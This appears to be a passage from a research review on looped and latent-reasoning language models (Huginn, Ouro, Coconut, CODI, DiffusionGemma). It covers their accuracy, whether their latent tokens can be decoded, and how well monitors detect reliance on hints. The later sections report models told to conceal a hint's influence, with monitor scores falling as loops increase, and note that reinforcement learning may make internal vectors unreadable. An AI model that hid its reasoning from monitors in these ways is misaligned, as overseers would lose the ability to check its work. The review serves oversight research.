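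Huginn was trained to predict the next token on about 800 billion tokens of text, with no reinforcement learning. The number of loops varied at random during training, averaging about 32. One earlier training run failed because the model learned to ignore the incoming state, so its predictions were equally good after 1 loop and after 32.

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) loops the whole stack of layers instead. The smaller of its two Ouro models has 1.4 billion parameters and runs its 24 layers four times. After each loop, a learned gate gives a probability λ of stopping, and the model stops once the cumulative probability reaches a threshold. If λ is 0.2 after the first loop and 0.5 after the second, the cumulative probability rises from 0.2 to 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, so a threshold of 0.5 stops the model after two loops.

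The Ouro-Thinking models also write out their reasoning, which they learned from supervised training on worked examples. Zhu and colleagues then tried reinforcement learning, but it brought no significant improvement. The standard software for generating text quickly assumes a fixed number of layers, whereas the gate varies the number of loops. Fixing the number of loops at four solved that problem but still didn't improve performance, perhaps because such small models had little left to gain.

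### Passing a vector forward in place of a word

The second design keeps the ordinary single pass through the layers but skips the conversion to words. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, studied two methods of this kind, Coconut and CODI:

1. The model reads the question and a marker that starts latent reasoning.
2. The last layer produces a vector. An ordinary model would use it to pick a token, but here the vector itself becomes the next input. CODI first passes it through a small extra network.
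3. The model repeats this a fixed number of times, six in these experiments.
4. A second marker switches the model back to text, and it writes the answer.

Passing each vector directly to the next position makes the model closer to a recurrent policy. Researchers call these vectors *latent tokens*. A latent token can hold more information than a word. For example, if "30" and "40" are both likely continuations, writing "30" discards "40", while a latent token can keep both.

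Coconut and CODI both learn from correct worked solutions, not through reinforcement learning. Coconut starts with a model that writes its steps, then replaces the written steps one by one with latent tokens. CODI trains the written and latent modes together, and trains an internal vector in the latent mode to match the corresponding one in the written mode.

### What added recurrence gains

Geiping and colleagues compared Huginn with a baseline model that had the same training data and number of parameters but went through the looped block only once. After 180 billion tokens of training, Huginn solved 9.0% of the problems in GSM8K, a test of school maths, while the baseline solved 1.8%. On SciQ, which mostly tests recall of scientific facts, the scores were closer, at 80.6% and 73.2%. After full training, going from 1 loop to 32 raised Huginn's GSM8K score from 0% to 34.8%. The baseline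 did far less computation than Huginn, so the comparison doesn't show that looping is better than adding new layers.

In those GSM8K tests, Huginn could also write out its steps. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, instructed it to give only the final answer. Its score then rose from 3.1% with 4 loops to 4.9% with 32, and did not improve further with up to 256. With written steps, the same model reached 24.9%. Extra loops greatly improved Huginn's reasoning when it wrote out its steps, but did little to make up for leaving them out.

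Each additional loop also adds less accuracy. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) pretrained models with four layers and up to 12 loops, and found that accuracy roughly follows α log D + β, where D is the number of layers the text passes through. Going from one loop to two therefore adds about as much accuracy as going from six to 12. On simple reasoning tasks, adding depth by looping had 1.19 times the effect of adding depth with new layers.

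Ouro shows larger gains. The 1.4-billion-parameter model scored 82.4% on a set of competition maths problems, compared with 59.6% for Qwen3-4B, an ordinary model with almost three times as many parameters. Both were base models that had not yet undergone reinforcement learning. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Ouro scored 67.4% and Qwen3-4B 73.2%. The two models had different training data, so the maths result can't be attributed to looping alone. In more controlled experiments, Zhu and colleagues found that looped and ordinary models store about the same amount of knowledge per parameter, but looped ones are better at combining facts.

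Looping saves parameters but not time. Each loop is another full pass through the shared layers, and standard software also stores separate attention data for each loop (*LoopCoder-v2*, 2026).

In a study of latent tokens, Dilgren and Wiegreffe measured accuracy with written reasoning, latent reasoning and no reasoning. The table shows their results for Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. GSM8k-Aug contains arithmetic problems, and ProsQA contains questions about whether something belongs to a category, given a set of "is a" statements.

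| Reasoning | GSM8k-Aug | Tokens per problem, GSM8k-Aug | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.1% | 4.2 | 87.8% |
| Written | 59.4% | 29.7 | 95.2% |
| Coconut | 35.7% | 10.2 | 97.6% |
| CODI | 56.0% | 13.2 | 99.0% |

CODI comes within 3.4 points of written reasoning in arithmetic with fewer than half the tokens, and both latent methods score higher than written reasoning on ProsQA. But the models in the table also differ in their training. To compare the modes under the same training, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models that could each answer in all three. With Llama, written reasoning then beat latent reasoning in arithmetic by 29.3 points for Coconut and 19.9 for CODI. On ProsQA, answering immediately scored within 0.4 points of latent reasoning, so much of the apparent benefit of latent tokens there had come from training on worked solutions.

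### Reading the latent tokens

Dilgren and Wiegreffe checked whether the models needed their latent tokens before trying to decode them. They inserted the end marker early to make the model answer with fewer latent tokens or none. On ProsQA and a similar logic task, the answer almost never changed, even with no latent tokens. Models that reasoned in writing needed 47% to 98% of their reasoning. Coconut can evidently solve these logic tasks without using its latent tokens, although earlier work had argued that it solves them by searching many paths at once in those tokens.

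In arithmetic, the models did need some of their latent tokens, so decoding those tokens made sense. *Vocabulary projection*, or the *logit lens*, compares a vector with the model's output weights for each token and lists the tokens that match best. One problem was to find the total time needed to solve three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. In a Coconut model, the top matches included 30, then 40, then 70, the results of the three steps in the correct solution.

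Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for such solutions automatically, looking for the right numbers in a possible order among the ten best matches for each latent token. Across four models, they found a complete correct solution for 65% to 93% of correct answers and 24% to 36% of wrong ones. When they searched for solutions to five random other problems, the best of the five appeared at most 8% of the time. These figures count numbers in the question as available to the model. When those numbers were not counted, the rate for correct answers fell to between 8% and 17% in three of the four models, whose latent tokens mostly held results rather than the numbers used to calculate them.

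As with linear probes, finding a number in the latent tokens doesn't prove that the model uses it. In a second test, Dilgren and Wiegreffe changed a number in the question and checked whether the decoded result changed with it. For example, if the person solves two crosswords instead of three, the 30 should become 20. In 93% of correct answers from Coconut on GPT-2, a small older model, every step of the solution passed at least one of three such checks. In 67%, every step passed all three. The latent tokens follow the calculation, but only editing the vectors themselves would show whether the answer depends on them.

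The evidence from Huginn is much weaker. Lu and colleagues gave it problems such as (9 + 8) × 2, and it solved only 19% of them. They selected 67 correctly answered problems with single-digit results and tracked how highly the intermediate and final results ranked in the decoded lists over 16 loops. If Huginn worked step by step, the intermediate result should have risen first. Instead, both rose quickly in the early loops, with no clear delay between them. In most examples the two results swapped order around the sixth loop, which might mean the model revises its answer, but Lu and colleagues left this for later work.

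The decoded text also depended on the decoding method. Applying the logit lens to one vector from the fourth layer of Huginn's looped block gave "unity" and "friendships", but passing the same vector through the model's coda gave digits. For the first layer, the logit lens worked better than the coda.

### Why the two results differ

Training probably explains part of the difference. Each of Coconut's latent tokens replaces a written step, and CODI learns to match a model that writes its steps, so training would favour keeping numbers in a recognisable form in both. Huginn's training never tied a particular loop to a particular step. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that their encouraging result may come from training on worked solutions.

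The vectors also come from different places in the network. A latent token is the output of the last layer, which in an ordinary model goes straight to the output weights. Most of Huginn's states only need to be usable by the next layer in the loop. Lu and colleagues suggest that the fourth layer is unusual because its output may go either to the next loop or to the coda.

Finally, the studies used different standards. Dilgren and Wiegreffe fine-tuned their models for arithmetic and looked for known solutions among ten candidates per latent token, while Lu and colleagues looked for a delay between two numbers in a model that was bad at the task. These results can't show that looped models are harder to read in general. Applying the changed-number test to Huginn would make the comparison fairer.

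### Whether an observer can detect a hint

An observer may not need to read every step of a model's reasoning to detect a particular property of it, such as whether the model relied on a hint. *Monitorability* is how well an observer can detect such a property. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) ran Ouro-Thinking with 4, 6 and 8 loops. In five of their eight tasks, the prompt included the correct answer as the user's guess. In some tests, it also included an instruction to hide the guess's influence. Another language model then read the chain of thought and flagged any reliance on the guess.

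For each question, the score is

score = min(F / R, 1), where R = (C₁ − C₀) / C₁

Here C₁ and C₀ are the shares of correct answers with and without the hint, and F is the share of correct hinted answers that the monitor flags. Suppose the model is right in one run out of four without the hint and in all four with it. Then R = 0.75, so the hint accounts for at least three-quarters of the successes. If the monitor flags two of the four hinted runs, F = 0.5 and the score is 0.5/0.75 = 0.67. The score doesn't penalise false alarms, so a monitor that flagged everything would always get 1.

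When the prompt told the smaller Ouro model to conceal the hint, increasing the loops from 4 to 8 lowered the score from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic questions, from 40.8% to 23.6% in science and from 54.4% to 43.6% in engineering. The other five tasks showed no consistent decline. Neither accuracy nor the length of the written reasoning explained the drops. However, Ouro finished its training with 4 loops, so 8 is an unusual setting. The extra loops may also have made the model better at obeying the instruction to conceal.

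Wang and colleagues also compared Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs through its 22 layers twice, with six ordinary models of similar size or depth. Under the same instruction, it averaged 78.8%, while the others ranged from 66.2% to 79.3%. The models differ in their data and later training, including any reinforcement learning, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of looping.

*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compared latent tokens with written reasoning more directly. The study used versions of Llama-3.2-1B that answered immediately, reasoned in writing, or reasoned in latent tokens using CODI or SIM-CoT, a variant of CODI that ties each latent token to a written step. All the models learned by supervised training or distillation, not reinforcement learning. On maths problems, giving CODI a correct hint initially lowered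 its accuracy from 55.5% to 30.7%, so Ferreira and colleagues trained all the models further to use hints.

A model counted as relying on the hint if adding the hint changed its answer to the hinted one. The monitors saw only the run with the hint. Their performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a higher score to a random case of reliance than to a random case without it, so 0.5 is chance. The averages below are calculated from the scores Ferreira and colleagues report for new datasets and the changes from the original datasets.

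| Model | Maths, visible text | Maths, decoded latent tokens | Maths, probe | Questions, visible text | Questions, decoded latent tokens | Questions, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.87 | – | 0.91 | 0.71 | – | 0.94 |
| Written | 0.92 | – | 0.91 | 0.68 | – | 0.81 |
| CODI | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| SIM-CoT | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

In maths, written reasoning helps the monitor because a model that relies on a hint often gives an answer that contradicts its working. The answer disagreed with the last written calculation in 79% of cases where the model relied on the hint and 4% of the others. Decoding the latent tokens recovers most of this advantage. In the question-answering task, which tests common sense, a model can write a plausible argument for whatever the hint suggests, so its text reveals no more than the answer alone. Probes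 on the model's activations at the answer mostly did best, but the probe for SIM-CoT fell to 0.53, barely above chance, on a new set of questions. Ferreira and colleagues tested only one small base model, which they had trained to follow hints.

*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) examines a related design. DiffusionGemma starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block in up to 48 steps, passing both tokens and vectors from one step to the next. If nobody can read what passes between the steps, its longest unreadable chain of calculation is at most about 28.6 times as long as that of Gemma 4, the corresponding ordinary model. If people can read it, the ratio is 1.1. Engels and colleagues restricted each vector to the tokens to which the model gave a probability above 3%, which resembles putting a quantized bottleneck into a recurrent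 policy. Benchmark performance did not fall, and most of these tokens were guesses at the final text at or near the same position. A monitor also did about as well with DiffusionGemma as with Gemma 4. Engels and colleagues warn that a large amount of reinforcement learning on outcomes could make such vectors much harder to read, which implies that DiffusionGemma has not had much of it.

*When Depth Adds Nothing* (Fatima) applies reinforcement learning to a looped transformer with only 2.3 million parameters, on a task where the input sometimes leaked information about the reward. Linear probes detected the property of interest perfectly at every loop, but so did probes on the model before reinforcement learning and probes on the input alone. The probes' success therefore shows nothing about what reinforcement learning put into the loops. A better test would use a property that the input doesn't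 reveal, such as whether the model used the leak when it could also have solved the task without it.
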